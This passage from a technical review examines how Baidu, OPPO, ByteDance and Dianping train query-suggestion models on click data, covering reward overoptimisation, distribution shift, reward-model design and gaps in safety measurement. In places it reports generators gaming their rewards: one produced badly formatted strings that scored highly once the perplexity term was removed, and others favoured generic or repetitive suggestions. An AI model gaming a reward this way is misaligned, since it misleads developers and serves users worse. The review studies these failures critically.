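| Follow-up questions | +6.2% | −0.5% | +103.6% | +119.9% | +63% |
| Writing snippets | +0.3% | +0.8% | +40.5% | +56.1% | +24% |
| Search-box hint | +3.1% | +7.2% | +64.5% | +77.9% | +42% |

Training on raw clicks barely helped on the first two tasks and sometimes made results worse. KTO and SimPO (a variant of DPO that needs no reference model) did no better on those tasks. Min and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of clicks. They suggest that the search-box hint did better because it shows a single suggestion, which makes it clearer what the user reacted to.

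The comparison favours predicted clicks because the same predictor was used to train and score the models. The live test partly eases this concern. The model trained for several rounds on predicted clicks gained far more with real users than the model fine-tuned on clicked lists, whose gain was about as small as the predictor had forecast.

The predictor also learned from far more data than the direct methods. The direct methods used 10,000 clicked lists, plus an equal number of negative examples where the method needed them. The predictor used two weeks of logs, which contained more than 20 million records of displayed suggestions in the GQS experiments. Averaging over that many records removes much of the randomness in individual clicks.

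DPO on raw clicks had another disadvantage, which was that its rejected list was newly generated and lacked the clicked suggestion. No user had seen that list, and some might have preferred it. The poor result is therefore weak evidence against learning from pairs of suggestions that users did see together. ByteDance, whose engineers criticise the use of click predictors as rewards, chose pairs of that kind.

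### Why live gains were about half the predicted ones

The live gains on the three tasks were 53%, 43% and 54% of the predicted gains. For follow-up questions, the predicted CTR rose from 12.3% to 27.1%. If the predictor's estimate for the initial model was right, the live gain of 63% brought the actual CTR to about 20%.

Min and colleagues explain that a predictor trained on the initial model's logs is less reliable for lists with extremely high click rates, because the logs contain so few of them. The comparison between methods supports this explanation, which amounts to distribution shift. Predictions were accurate for the model that had changed little and much too high for the one that had changed most.

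The comparison between tasks fits less well. Writing snippets had the largest shortfall, whereas follow-up questions should have had it if the error grew steadily with the predicted gain. Snippets had the smallest predicted gain, and their predictor was the most accurate on stored logs. Their shortfall may be larger because a list of eight snippets gives beam search more chances to pick suggestions that the predictor overrates, but this is only a guess, since the tasks differ in other ways too.

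The formula for combining suggestions probably doesn't explain why the live gain was smaller than predicted. The formula assumes that clicks are independent, which would overstate the value of near-copies, but the search-box task has only one suggestion and its live gain was still only 54% of the prediction.

Distribution shift is harder to separate from maximization bias, in which selecting candidates by predicted score tends to favour those whose scores are too high by chance. Either would produce a gap that grows with optimisation. To tell them apart, Baidu could have compared the predictor's estimates with real clicks on lists from the new model, chosen at random rather than by score, and checked whether the predictor's ranking accuracy had fallen. Min and colleagues report no such test.

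Clicks still rose substantially on all three tasks. On the overoptimisation curves, this corresponds to the stage where the predicted score has risen more than the real one, but the real one has not yet started to fall. Min and colleagues also found that the gain in the live test grew during the week, which they interpreted as a sign of better user experience. People may equally have been getting used to clicking the suggestions, and the test had no measure of satisfaction that would distinguish the two explanations.

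In other products, a higher predicted gain has gone with a lower live gain. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a production test of a system that arranges items in a list and is judged by sales per user. Training against a single reward model gave a predicted gain of 33.7% and a live gain of 1.41%. Training against several reward models, with a penalty where they disagreed, gave a lower predicted gain of 28.7% but a higher live gain of 2.63%. According to the paper, the predicted and live figures measure different quantities, so the reversal is consistent with overoptimisation but does not prove it.

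### Near-duplicates and long queries

GQR's search for high predicted CTR often produced lists containing questions with nearly the same meaning, because high-scoring suggestions tend to follow similar patterns. The team used a larger language model to find these overlaps and filter them out of the preferred lists.

The predictor also tended to score longer queries higher, and the generator's output could grow sharply over several rounds of DPO. To counter this, the team pairs the preferred and rejected candidates that are closest in length. DPO learns from the differences within a pair, so candidates of similar length do little to push the generator toward longer output. The predictor is still biased toward length, however, and the team could not use this method to correct for a surface pattern it had not noticed.

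Human raters found that suggestions from the models trained on predicted clicks were much more closely related to the user's query than the initial model's, but more often repeated the query, the answer or each other. Min and colleagues consider some conflict between relevance and avoiding repetition natural, since a suggestion that stays close to the query is more likely to repeat it. Without the filter, predicted CTR was slightly higher and repetition was much worse, so the predictor alone would have favoured the more repetitive lists.

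Repetition can also build up across users as a system learns from its own logs. *Bridging Passive and Active* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a ByteDance product that picks opening questions from a fixed pool, 1% of the questions received 70% of all displays. Baidu adds randomness when its live model writes suggestions, partly to make later logs more varied.

### Adding diversity to the loss

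GQS builds diversity into training. It scores each list by the sum of its predicted click probabilities, $r(Y) = \sum_j \hat p(q_j)$. The preferred list $Y_c$ is the highest-scoring one that passes a minimum standard of diversity. The rejected list $Y_r$ must score more than two standard deviations below the average of the candidates, which for bell-shaped scores is about one list in 44. A second set of pairs, $Y_c^{\text{div}}$ and $Y_r^{\text{div}}$, contains lists with similar predicted CTR but clearly different diversity, with the more diverse one preferred. The full loss is

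$$L = \sigma\big(\gamma\,[\,r(Y_c) - r(Y_r)\,]\big)\, L_{\text{DPO}}(Y_c, Y_r) + \lambda\, L_{\text{DPO}}(Y_c^{\text{div}}, Y_r^{\text{div}}).$$

The factor in front of the first term gives more influence to pairs with a larger difference in predicted clicks, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly it grows with that difference. The preferred list normally scores higher, so the factor normally lies between 0.5 and 1, and within that range one pair can count at most twice as much as another. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of diversity.

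The results below cover the first two GQR tasks. Relevance and diversity are scores out of 100, and CTR is the percentage gain over the initial model.

| Training | Follow-ups: CTR | Relevance | Diversity | Snippets: CTR | Relevance | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial SFT model | 0 | 80.5 | 85.6 | 0 | 84.9 | 81.4 |
| DPO on raw clicks | −1.4 | 80.9 | 83.9 | +1.5 | 84.7 | 76.8 |
| SFT on predicted clicks | +19.4 | 84.1 | 80.1 | +4.5 | 87.3 | 75.1 |
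| DPO on predicted clicks | +60.2 | 91.2 | 65.7 | +25.5 | 95.8 | 59.4 |
| GQS | +70.4 | 94.6 | 86.0 | +30.7 | 98.1 | 82.1 |

DPO on predicted clicks made follow-up questions more relevant but much less diverse. GQS restored diversity to its original level and raised CTR and relevance further. The diversity term needed only a small weight. With $\lambda = 0.1$, CTR rose by 70.5% and diversity was 86.0. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 barely changed either, but lowering it to 0.001 reduced diversity to 66.2. The trade-off between clicks and diversity therefore seems to have come mostly from the choice of training pairs, and Baidu could avoid it without giving up clicks.

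The diversity scores need some caution. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored both relevance and diversity. According to the published paper, it also scored diversity when the team selected training lists, so the generator was trained to do well on scores from the same model that later evaluated it. In the July 2025 version, Min and colleagues instead describe a separate model for selecting training lists, trained on a small set of human labels. The two versions report identical results, so it is unclear which model's scores guided the training. The rise in relevance is more credible because relevance was not part of the reward and GQR's human raters saw the same trend.

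It is also unclear whether the CTR figures are predicted or live. Min and colleagues mention large-scale A/B tests of GQS, but they report no separate live results and do not say which kind of CTR the column shows. The gains of 60% and 26% for DPO suggest live data, because they are close to GQR's live gains of 63% and 24% and far below the 104% and 40% that GQR's predictor gave for one round of DPO. But the paper gives CTR for more than 20 variants on the follow-up task, including one trained on only ten pairs, and a company would be unlikely to show all of these to users. The 70% gain therefore needs confirmation before it can be treated as a live result.

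A third paper on the same assistant, *Proactive Guidance of Multi-Turn Conversation in Industrial Search* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives clearer evidence that clicks and diversity can rise together. It reports absolute live rates and uses trained annotators to judge quality. Each preferred list used in training starts with a suggestion that a real user clicked. A selection rule then adds others, giving equal weight to predicted clicks and to difference from the suggestions already chosen. This training raised live CTR from 20.81% to 25.28%, and the share of suggestions that annotators accepted rose from 82.6% to 86.1%.

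Those figures used candidates from four search groups, which the algorithm made to differ in wording. With one group, live CTR was only 22.54% and the accepted share fell to 82.1%, though the fall in accepted share is too small to mean much on its own. With eight groups, both measures were lower than with four. Most of the improvement in this assistant came before any training on clicks, when the team taught the model to follow changes in the user's goal and to imitate suggestions from a larger model, and CTR rose from 10.15% to 20.81%.

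Liu and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen unit later used a reward that gave a weight of 0.4 to predicted clicks and 0.6 to a language model's check against written quality criteria, to stop the generator from exploiting surface patterns. The live click-through rate was 16.7% higher than with the production model. The "good, same, bad" score from human raters fell by 0.09 when the team removed the written criteria and by 0.11 when it removed the click reward. Predicted clicks evidently carried some information about quality that the criteria missed.

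### Recalibrating the predictor

GQS also tries to correct distribution shift without collecting new clicks. After each round of DPO, the team retrains the predictor on the old logs but gives more weight to lists that the new generator would be more likely to write. For a logged list $Y$ in context $x$, the weight is

$$w(Y) = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\pi_t(Y \mid x)}{\pi_0(Y \mid x)},\ 1-\epsilon,\ 1+\epsilon\right),$$

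where $\pi_0$ is the model that produced the logs, $\pi_t$ is the current generator, and clipping keeps the weight between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. The predictor's usual loss on each list is multiplied by this weight. The method is called importance weighting.

Clipping prevents a few unusual lists from dominating, but it also limits the correction. The ratio compares probabilities for a whole list, so small differences between tokens' probabilities under the two models multiply. If the new model makes each of 30 tokens 1.2 times as likely, the list becomes about 240 times as likely, but clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ would cap its weight at 1.2. Most weights would be at the upper or lower limit, and would reflect little more than whether the new model makes a list more or less likely. Reweighting also cannot provide click data for kinds of suggestions that the old model never showed.

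Even so, Min and colleagues report a clear benefit on follow-up questions. The CTR gain rose from 63.05% to 70.50% over several rounds with recalibration, but only to 64.08% with a fixed predictor. Improvement stopped after about three rounds, and CTR on writing snippets then fell slightly. If these are predicted rates, the comparison depends on which predictor produced them, which Min and colleagues do not specify.

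Independent experiments offer some support for the idea. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show mathematically why a reward model can score a changing generator's text wrongly even with unlimited data. If the reward model cannot represent human preferences perfectly, training it on the old generator's text concentrates its errors on kinds of text that generator seldom produces, which may be the kinds the new generator produces.

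They tested reweighting on a summarisation task, using a larger reward model instead of human judges. Summaries from a one-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard RL and 73.6% after two reweighted updates of the reward model. But the method also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the previous stage's model instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, changing the penalty alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so most of the improvement did not need reweighting.

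The weighting in these experiments was also very weak. Ackermann and colleagues raised the ratios to the power 0.001 to keep them stable, which by itself turns a ratio of a million into a weight of about 1.014. The results suggest recalibration is promising, but collecting fresh clicks on the new model's suggestions is still a more direct remedy.

### The missing safety measurements

Neither GQR nor GQS reports a safety result. GQR's raters judged how related and how repetitive the suggestions were, and GPT-4o judged similar qualities for GQS. Li and colleagues come closest, with guidelines that rule out illegal, false and sensationalist suggestions. They don't report violations separately, so we can't tell whether training on clicks made them more or less common.

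This gap matters more for GQS because its generator and click predictor both receive profile features such as age and interests. Training could teach the generator which suggestions attract particular groups of users. If one group received more alarming or misleading suggestions as a result, average scores for relevance and diversity might not change noticeably.

### Cleaning the click labels: ToolRec

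Baidu deals with noisy clicks by averaging them in a predictor. ToolRec, an OPPO system from June 2026, trains directly on recorded clicks but adjusts the weight of each one. Luo and colleagues first assembled a catalogue of 708 phone functions, such as freeing up storage. For each conversation, a search step gives the generator only the most relevant of these functions.

The first adjustment depends on how often a user clicks. If $u$ is the user's own click-through rate, the weight is

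$$w_u = 1 \mp 0.25\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{u - 0.07}{s}\right),$$

with the minus sign for clicks and the plus sign for non-clicks. The scale $s$ reflects how much click rates vary between users, and three-quarters of users have a rate below 0.07. A rare click from someone who seldom clicks can count up to 1.25 times as much as usual. A non-click from the same person can count as little as 0.75 times.

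The second adjustment favours suggestions that start a phone function. A click on the most popular of these tools counts 2.25 times as much as an ordinary click, and the bonus shrinks quickly for less popular ones. A tool suggestion that nobody clicks has a weight of zero, so it is never penalised. Luo and colleagues adopted this rule to stop the model from defaulting to safe, general suggestions. Besides removing noise, it builds in the designers' view that users want tools.

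In the main live test, ToolRec had a higher CTR but slightly lower judged relevance. The special treatment of tools probably did not cause the fall in relevance, since ordinary KTO, without either adjustment, scored 95.6% against ToolRec's 95.7%. At Baidu, relevance instead rose with training on predicted clicks. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because OPPO's model was already close to the maximum relevance score and the two companies define relevance differently. Luo and colleagues did not measure safety either.

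A second live test, a week later, compared the adjustments. CTR was 30.5% with ordinary KTO, 30.9% with user weights alone and 30.8% with a fixed bonus for tools. Combining the weights and the bonus gave 31.6%, and making the bonus depend on a tool's popularity raised this to 32.3%. The full system beat ordinary KTO by 5.7% in relative terms, compared with only 1.0% in the main test. Each version received more than 400,000 clicks, so chance variation in individual clicks would not normally explain the difference between the tests, and Luo and colleagues do not discuss it. It is therefore uncertain how much cleaning the labels helps.

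The results for users who seldom click are a better reason to adjust the labels. Ordinary KTO lowered their CTR from the untuned model's 9.39% to 9.04%, even though it raised the average across all users. With ToolRec, their CTR was 9.45%.

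## ByteDance's Cici: a click reward held in check by other rewards

Yin and colleagues at ByteDance also trained a reward model on clicks, but used it as only one of several scores to guide the generator. They used RL, whereas Min and colleagues at Baidu used DPO on predicted clicks. Yin's team found a click-trained reward "far from sufficient" for RL and added rules, two other judges and a penalty for unusual text.

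Cici is a general assistant that ByteDance launched in August 2023, mainly for markets such as the Philippines, Indonesia and Latin America. According to Pandaily's *ByteDance’s Overseas AI Assistant Dola Surpasses 10 Million Daily Active Users* (2025), the company had renamed it Dola by the end of 2025. Cici offers three suggestions at a time, and the team's stated objective is the probability that the user clicks any of them.

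### Pairs of clicked and ignored suggestions

Over seven weeks the team collected 950,000 pairs of clicked and ignored suggestions from live conversations and balanced them across languages and types of request.

To reduce position bias, the team keeps only clicks on the second or third suggestion and pairs each with an ignored suggestion from higher up the list. This filter may introduce another bias. If the generator usually writes the most obvious next question first, the reward model will learn to score obvious questions lower. The paper reports no check for this.

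The team compared three kinds of reward model. The ordinary pairwise model gives each suggestion a single score. The paired model takes two suggestions at once and estimates the probability that one is better. The Gaussian model gives each suggestion a mean score and a standard deviation, which is meant to show how reliable the score is.

### The Gaussian reward model

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, introduced the approach that ByteDance adapted. They object to single scores because RL treats them all as equally reliable, including those for text that the reward model has hardly seen.

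Write $\mu$ for the mean and $s$ for the standard deviation, with $w$ marking the clicked suggestion and $l$ the ignored one. ByteDance's loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_w - \mu_l}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,(s_w^2 + s_l^2)}}\right) + \lambda\left(s_w^2 - 2\ln s_w + s_l^2 - 2\ln s_l\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the ordinary pairwise loss, and $\pi$ is the number 3.14.

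The numerator is the difference between the mean scores, so training pushes the clicked suggestion's score above the ignored one's, as in the ordinary pairwise loss. The denominator grows when either score is more uncertain, which moves the prediction towards 50%. If the clicked suggestion leads by one point, the model gives it a 68% chance of being preferred when both standard deviations are 1, but only 59% when both are 3. If it trails by one point, the same increase in uncertainty raises its chance from 32% to 41%. Greater uncertainty therefore raises the loss on pairs the model ranks correctly and lowers it on pairs it ranks wrongly, so the model learns larger standard deviations for the kinds of text on which it is often wrong.

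The part multiplied by $\lambda$ keeps each standard deviation close to 1, where $s^2 - 2\ln s$ is smallest. Without it, the model can lower its loss by multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same factor, which doesn't improve its ranking of suggestions at all. When the team trained without this part, standard deviations reached about 15 and training became unstable. (The paper prints this part with the opposite sign, which would drive the standard deviations away from 1, but its derivation makes clear that it is a penalty.)

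Sun and colleagues estimated the predicted preference by averaging 1,000 random draws. Yin and colleagues found such averages unstable even with 2,000 draws. They used the fraction above instead, which is a close approximation and needs no sampling.

During RL, ByteDance subtracts the standard deviation from the reward, which favors suggestions whose scores are both high and certain. Sun and colleagues had tried the same penalty on general chat answers and found it worse than an alternative, which measures how much an answer's score distribution overlaps with those of other recent answers. They preferred overlap because whether a standard deviation is large depends on how far apart the mean scores are. With the overlap penalty, the trained model's answers beat GPT-4o's in up to 54.7% of comparisons, against 49.1% with an ordinary pairwise reward, and the win rate peaked at step 960 instead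 of step 640. ByteDance did not use the overlap measure because it compares two suggestions, and RL needs a separate reward for each. Sun and colleagues had already dealt with that by averaging over many comparisons. The plain standard deviation may work better at ByteDance, where the loss keeps it on a common scale, but nobody has compared the two penalties on suggestions.

It is also unclear what the standard deviation measures. A score can be uncertain because users disagree, which more data would not resolve, or because the reward model has seen too little similar text. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, uses confidence bounds to measure the second kind. ByteDance's standard deviation comes from click pairs alone and may mostly reflect disagreement among users. If so, it would give little warning of unfamiliar text. Sun and colleagues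 found higher uncertainty on unfamiliar material, such as legal questions and Japanese text, but they used the overlap measure.

ByteDance's own evidence does not settle the matter. The team computed a confidence score for each pair, $(\mu_w-\mu_l)^2 / 4(s_w+s_l)^2$, and found that the reward model was right more often when confidence was high. But the score includes the difference between the means, and a larger difference would normally go with higher accuracy even in a model without standard deviations. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) has a similar gap. It reports that its uncertainty estimates identify the more reliable scores on three preference datasets, but leaves broader tests in RL for later.

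### What the reward model learned from clicks

The team scored a number of suggestions to see which features the reward model responded to. These are some of the published examples:

| User's request | Suggestion | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "make 10 questions related to computer" | Make it more specific to a particular type of computer. | 3.34 |
| | it more specific to a particular type of computer. | 2.56 |
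| | Make it more engaging. | 2.51 |
| | Can you focus on a particular type of computer? | 0.14 |
| "Honesty definition for Grade 1" | Make it more specific. | 2.34 |
| | Make it more formal. | 2.31 |
| | Make it more engaging. | 1.44 |
| | Make it more concrete. | 1.22 |
| "Oath in tagalog" | Make it more formal. | 1.82 |
| | Make it more concise. | 1.80 |
| | Make it more engaging. | 1.14 |

Suggestions that begin with a command such as "Make" or "Add" score far above questions with much the same meaning. If these scores come from the ordinary pairwise model, as the paper's wording suggests, the difference between 3.34 for a command and 0.14 for a question predicts that users would prefer the command 96% of the time. Replacing "specific" with "concrete" cuts the score from 2.34 to 1.22, so by the same calculation users would prefer the original 75% of the time. The fragment "it more specific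 to a particular type of computer" scores more than two points above the complete question. For a definition of honesty meant for first-graders, a suggestion to make it more formal scores well above one to make it more engaging.

Yin and colleagues also point to generic lines like "Make it more engaging", which score well after unrelated requests. But pairwise training only compares suggestions within one conversation. Adding the same amount to every score in a conversation would change nothing, so a positive score means little by itself. The paper lists only generic suggestions after the Tagalog request, so readers can't tell whether a suggestion about oaths would have scored higher. The computer request is better evidence, because the generic line scored higher than both the question and "Add specific details to a particular type of computer", which scored 1.95.

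The team argues that these patterns do not necessarily make the reward model unreliable, because they reflect common preferences in the live data. That is plausible for commands such as "Make it more concise", which suits almost any piece of writing and saves the user some typing. It is a weak explanation for the broken fragment's score, since few users can have seen such a suggestion, let alone preferred it. Even when a preference is real, it can be a poor guide once the generator puts the favoured line in every list. The team recognises that the generator could exploit such patterns and gives this as a reason for constraining the RL stage.

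### Rules and other judges

Several of the constraints are simple rules. A list gets 1 point if it contains exactly three suggestions in the required format and 0 otherwise. A suggestion gets full marks for length if it has 12 words or fewer, and loses 0.2 for each word over 12, so it gets nothing at 17 words. Another rule penalises suggestions in a different language from the user's query. In conversations identified as unsafe, the generator gets a large penalty unless it outputs a refusal marker.

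The diversity rule scores a list as 1 minus the average word overlap between its three pairs of suggestions, where overlap is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the pair. "Make it more engaging" and "Make it more concise" share three of five distinct words, an overlap of 0.6. A list of three such lines would score only 0.4, so the rule discourages one of the shortcuts above. A single generic line in an otherwise varied list barely lowers the score. Like other measures of word overlap, the rule also misses repeated meaning when the wording differs. For example, "How to learn Python" and "Python tutorials" have an overlap of only 0.2.

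For quality, the team asks a large language model to mark each suggestion 1 or 0 against written criteria, because they consider language models unreliable at scoring subtle preferences directly. However, the only reason for a 0 in the published prompt is that the suggestion is meaningless, such as "Hello", so "Make it more engaging" would pass. The team also uses a ready-made reward model from Skywork, which is less likely to share the quirks of Cici's click logs because its scores do not come from them.

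### Perplexity as a sign of unfamiliar text

The remaining constraint uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a suggestion $y$ of $T$ tokens in context $x$, its logarithm under the reference model is

$$\log \mathrm{ppl}(y \mid x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Low perplexity means the text is likely under the reference model. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2 and its logarithm is 0.69. At 0.05 per token, they rise to 20 and 3.0. The paper's equation is loosely written and makes a suggestion's probability proportional to its log perplexity, which would mean that likely text has high perplexity.

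The team reasons that the reward model was trained on suggestions from the reference model, so text with high perplexity under the reference model is probably unlike the reward model's training data. Penalising high perplexity keeps the generator away from such text.

The RL objective also includes a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.1, which does a similar job. The paper describes it as a penalty on distance from the previous version of the generator. If the team implemented it that way, it limits how far the generator moves in one update but not how far it drifts over the whole of training, so the perplexity term is the main thing keeping the generator close to its starting point. Neither term penalizes fluent suggestions much, whether they are generic or teasers.

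### Setting the weights

The total reward is a weighted sum, so a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another, which systems at Dianping and Alibaba avoid by multiplying scores. The team set the weights in two stages. They started with logistic regression on pairs of high-quality and low-quality suggestions, choosing weights $w_j$ so that for as many pairs as possible

$$\sum_j w_j\,(r_w^j - r_l^j) > 0,$$

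where $r_w^j$ and $r_l^j$ are the scores of the better and the worse suggestion on component $j$. An extra cost on large weights discourages reliance on any single component.

When the team trained with these weights, the total reward rose, but some components fell steadily while others rose sharply, and the resulting models were often poor. The team thinks the regression fitted the weights to the old generator's text, so the weights stopped being suitable as the generator changed. Another, simpler problem may be that regression can't learn how much a rule matters when both suggestions in every pair already satisfy it. If nearly all the suggestions in the data were in the right language, for example, the language rule would get almost no weight, however badly a later generator might break it.

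The team then adjusted the weights by hand, raising the weight of any component that fell during RL and lowering the weight of any that accounted for most of the increase. They trained again and repeated the process until every component rose steadily. They call this Pareto optimality, though the term normally describes a state in which no component can improve without another getting worse. Checking that every measured component improves is a sensible precaution against the collapse that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe for attributes outside the reward, but it protects only the attributes the team scored. The paper does not give the final weights, so readers cannot tell how much the click reward counted.

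### Clicks and usefulness rose together

The team tested each version on Cici for seven days with 5% of traffic. They also counted how many suggestions were useful in 100 test conversations, with three suggestions per conversation. A language model labelled the suggestions first, and six human experts reviewed the labels. The table shows changes from the original prompted model, along with the share of 200 unsafe conversations in which each version correctly offered no suggestions.

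| Version | Useful suggestions | Live CTR | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 0 | 0 | 75.5% |
| SFT | +39 | +24.7% | 88.0% |
| Fine-tuned on top-scoring suggestions | +65 | +30.4% | 87.0% |
| RL, ordinary pairwise reward | +74 | +31.2% | 91.5% |
| RL, paired reward | +78 | +31.3% | 90.5% |
| RL, Gaussian reward | +80 | +34.0% | 90.5% |

A gain of 80 is large, since it means 0.8 more useful suggestions per list of three. Most of the extra clicks came from SFT, and much of the SFT gain depended on how the team built the training lists. When they trained the generator to copy every list that had received a click, CTR rose by 11.3%. When they instead trained a larger model on single clicked suggestions and had it write new lists for the generator to imitate, CTR rose by 24.7%. RL with the Gaussian reward then raised CTR by 7.5% relative to the SFT model and roughly doubled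 the gain in usefulness.

The evidence that the Gaussian reward works better than the ordinary one is weaker. Its CTR was about 2% higher in relative terms, and six more of its 300 suggestions were useful. The paper gives no error margins, baseline CTR or number of displays, so the difference may be due to chance.

The version that relies most on click scores alone was fine-tuned on top-scoring suggestions. The team had the SFT model write 50 candidates per conversation, ranked them with the ordinary pairwise reward, removed duplicates and trained on the best three. CTR rose nearly as much as under RL with the same reward, while usefulness rose somewhat less. But this method optimises less strongly than RL, and the team does not report RL on the click reward alone, which would have shown how much damage the other rewards prevent.

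They did remove components one at a time from the full system. The gain in usefulness fell from 80 to:

- 40 without the perplexity term
- 44 without the Gaussian reward
- 59 without the Skywork reward
- 62 without the diversity rule
- 73 without the language model's quality check

Without the perplexity term, the generator sometimes hacked the reward by producing badly formatted strings that scored highly, and usefulness fell back to the SFT level. Without the Gaussian reward, the rules and general-purpose judges together achieved little more than SFT, so the click data evidently contained information about usefulness that the other scores lacked. The losses from removing each of the five components add up to 122, about three times what RL added. The components therefore depend on one another, and the gain can't be divided among them.

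Yin and colleagues did not test these weaker versions on live users because the ratings had fallen so far. This spared users some bad suggestions, but it also means we don't know how clicks changed. If CTR had stayed high while usefulness halved, this would have been unusually direct evidence from a real product that a high CTR doesn't guarantee good suggestions.

The usefulness ratings may also miss the shortcuts that the click reward had learned. The rating guidelines list many faults, including false information, repetition and excessive detail, but have no category for generic suggestions. A rater could reasonably count "Make it more concise" as useful after almost any long answer. The paper does not report how often the final model writes such suggestions.

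### Accuracy on a changed generator

The team also measured how well the reward models predicted real clicks on suggestions from the generator fine-tuned on top-scoring candidates. In the fourth week after the training data ended, the ordinary pairwise model judged 67.5% of pairs from the usual generator correctly, but only 58.6% of pairs from the fine-tuned one. The Gaussian model fell from 67.7% to 59.0%, and the paired model from 66.1% to 56.3%. The ordinary and Gaussian models lost about half of their advantage over guessing. The passage of time did not cause the drop, since their accuracy on the usual generator's suggestions had not declined over the four weeks.

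The team attributes this to distribution shift, which is probably part of the explanation. But the fine-tuned generator had learned from the three best-scoring suggestions out of 50, so most of its suggestions should score well. Choosing between two strong suggestions is harder than choosing between a strong and a weak one, even without distribution shift. The team could have separated the two effects by comparing accuracy across generators on pairs with equally large score differences. The RL versions' text may well have shifted further than this generator's, but the paper gives no accuracy figures for it.

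Accuracy on the changed text was also a poor predictor of live results. The paired model had the lowest accuracy on that text, yet RL with it raised CTR by 31.3%, about the same as with the ordinary pairwise model. Three reward models are too few to establish a pattern, and the other rewards may have compensated for the paired model's mistakes.

### What 200 unsafe conversations can show

Safety accuracy rose from 75.5% for the prompted model (151 correct refusals out of 200) to 90.5% for the final one (181 out of 200). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the usual formula for error margins, which relies on the central limit theorem, can be badly wrong on small tests. Wilson's method works better on small samples, and gives a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 81% for the prompted model and 86% to 94% for the final one. These intervals don't overlap, so the improvement is very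 unlikely to be due to chance.

Most of the improvement in refusals came before RL. The SFT model already refused correctly in 176 cases, only five fewer than the final model. Even if RL corrected five mistakes and introduced none, a split that uneven would happen by chance about one time in 16. The test is too small to show whether RL with the Gaussian reward made the model safer than SFT had.

It is also too small to detect rare failures reliably. If one kind of unsafe conversation makes up 1 in 500 of the total, a random sample of 200 would miss it about two times in three. A model that always refused would score 100%, because every conversation in the test was unsafe. The usefulness test partly guards against that, since needless refusals would lower the count of useful suggestions. Neither test gives a separate figure for harmful suggestions in ordinary conversations, where a click reward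 has the most room to favour something alarming or misleading.

The rise in safety accuracy can't be credited to clicks either, because the team included 3,000 unsafe conversations in the SFT data and 2,000 in the RL data, and gave refusal its own reward. The closest thing to a test of click training alone is again the version fine-tuned on top-scoring suggestions, which the team selected using the click reward and no safety reward. That version refused correctly in 174 cases, two fewer than the SFT model it started from, which is no clear change.

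## Dianping and Alibaba: multiplying scores so that no goal is neglected

Dianping, Meituan's Chinese local review app, and Alibaba's international shopping business multiply the parts of their rewards instead of adding them as ByteDance does. A suggestion then has to do reasonably well on every goal to earn a high reward.

### Averages and geometric means

Suppose one suggestion scores 1.0 for predicted clicks and 0.01 for quality, and another scores 0.5 on both. Their ordinary averages are 0.505 and 0.5, so training on the average slightly favours the first, which is almost useless. The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product, which is 0.1 for the first suggestion and 0.5 for the second.

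With $c$ for the click score, $q$ for the quality score and a weight $\alpha$ on quality, the two kinds of reward are

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)\,c, \qquad R_{\text{geo}} = q^{\alpha}\, c^{\,1-\alpha}.$$

In the sum with equal weights, a gain of 0.1 in the click score always offsets a loss of 0.1 in the quality score, however low quality already is. In the geometric mean, proportional changes matter, so halving the quality score cancels the benefit of doubling the click score. For the suggestion with a click score of 1.0 and a quality score of 0.01, a tiny improvement in quality adds 100 times as much reward as an equal improvement in clicks.

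*C-MORAL* (2026), a paper on designing molecules with language models, argues that averaging drives training to extremes, where the model maximises an easy property and gives up another. Whether this happens depends on the shape of the trade-off. Suppose a model can either score 1 on one goal and 0 on the other, or reach some compromise. If the compromise scores 0.25 on both goals, the extremes have the higher average (0.5 against 0.25), but the compromise has the higher geometric mean (0.25 against 0). If the compromise scores 0.7 on both, it also has the higher average, so multiplying adds little.

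Designers can also protect weak scores without multiplying. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sum but first transforms the scores, using the economic idea of diminishing returns. In a test on general chat answers, a harmlessness score below zero counts double, and a positive score $r$ counts only as $\ln(1+r)$. A score of −2 becomes −4, and a score of 3 becomes about 1.4. Excluding ties, the resulting model beat one trained on the plain sum in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons. The judge and the reward models all came from Google's Gemma family, so the result is less independent than human ratings would be. A high enough helpfulness score can still offset a negative harmlessness score, even though the negative score counts double.

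### Choosing clicks by significance test

*Consistency-Aware Online Multi-Objective Alignment for Related Search Query Generation* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes Dianping's system, CMAQ. The app shows one suggested search under each post. The team wants the suggestion to attract clicks and to lead people beyond what the post covers, which the team calls topic expansion.

To learn about clicks, the team compares pairs of queries that each appeared more than 100 times under the same post. It keeps a pair only if the click-through rates differ at $p < 0.01$ in a z-test, which measures a difference against the variation expected by chance. Suppose readers clicked one query 20 times in 200 displays and another 8 times in 200. The rates are 10% and 4%, but $z$ is 2.35, below the required 2.58, so the team would discard the pair. With the same rates and 500 displays each, $z$ would be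 3.7 and the team would keep the pair.

This gave 328,328 pairs. The reward model trained on them picked the more-clicked query 91.9% of the time, compared with about 67% for ByteDance's best reward models. Dianping's task was much easier, because each label is based on at least 100 displays and the test excludes pairs with similar click rates. The queries that a generator writes for a single post probably differ less in appeal than the queries in these pairs, so the reward model is likely to make more mistakes when scoring them during training.

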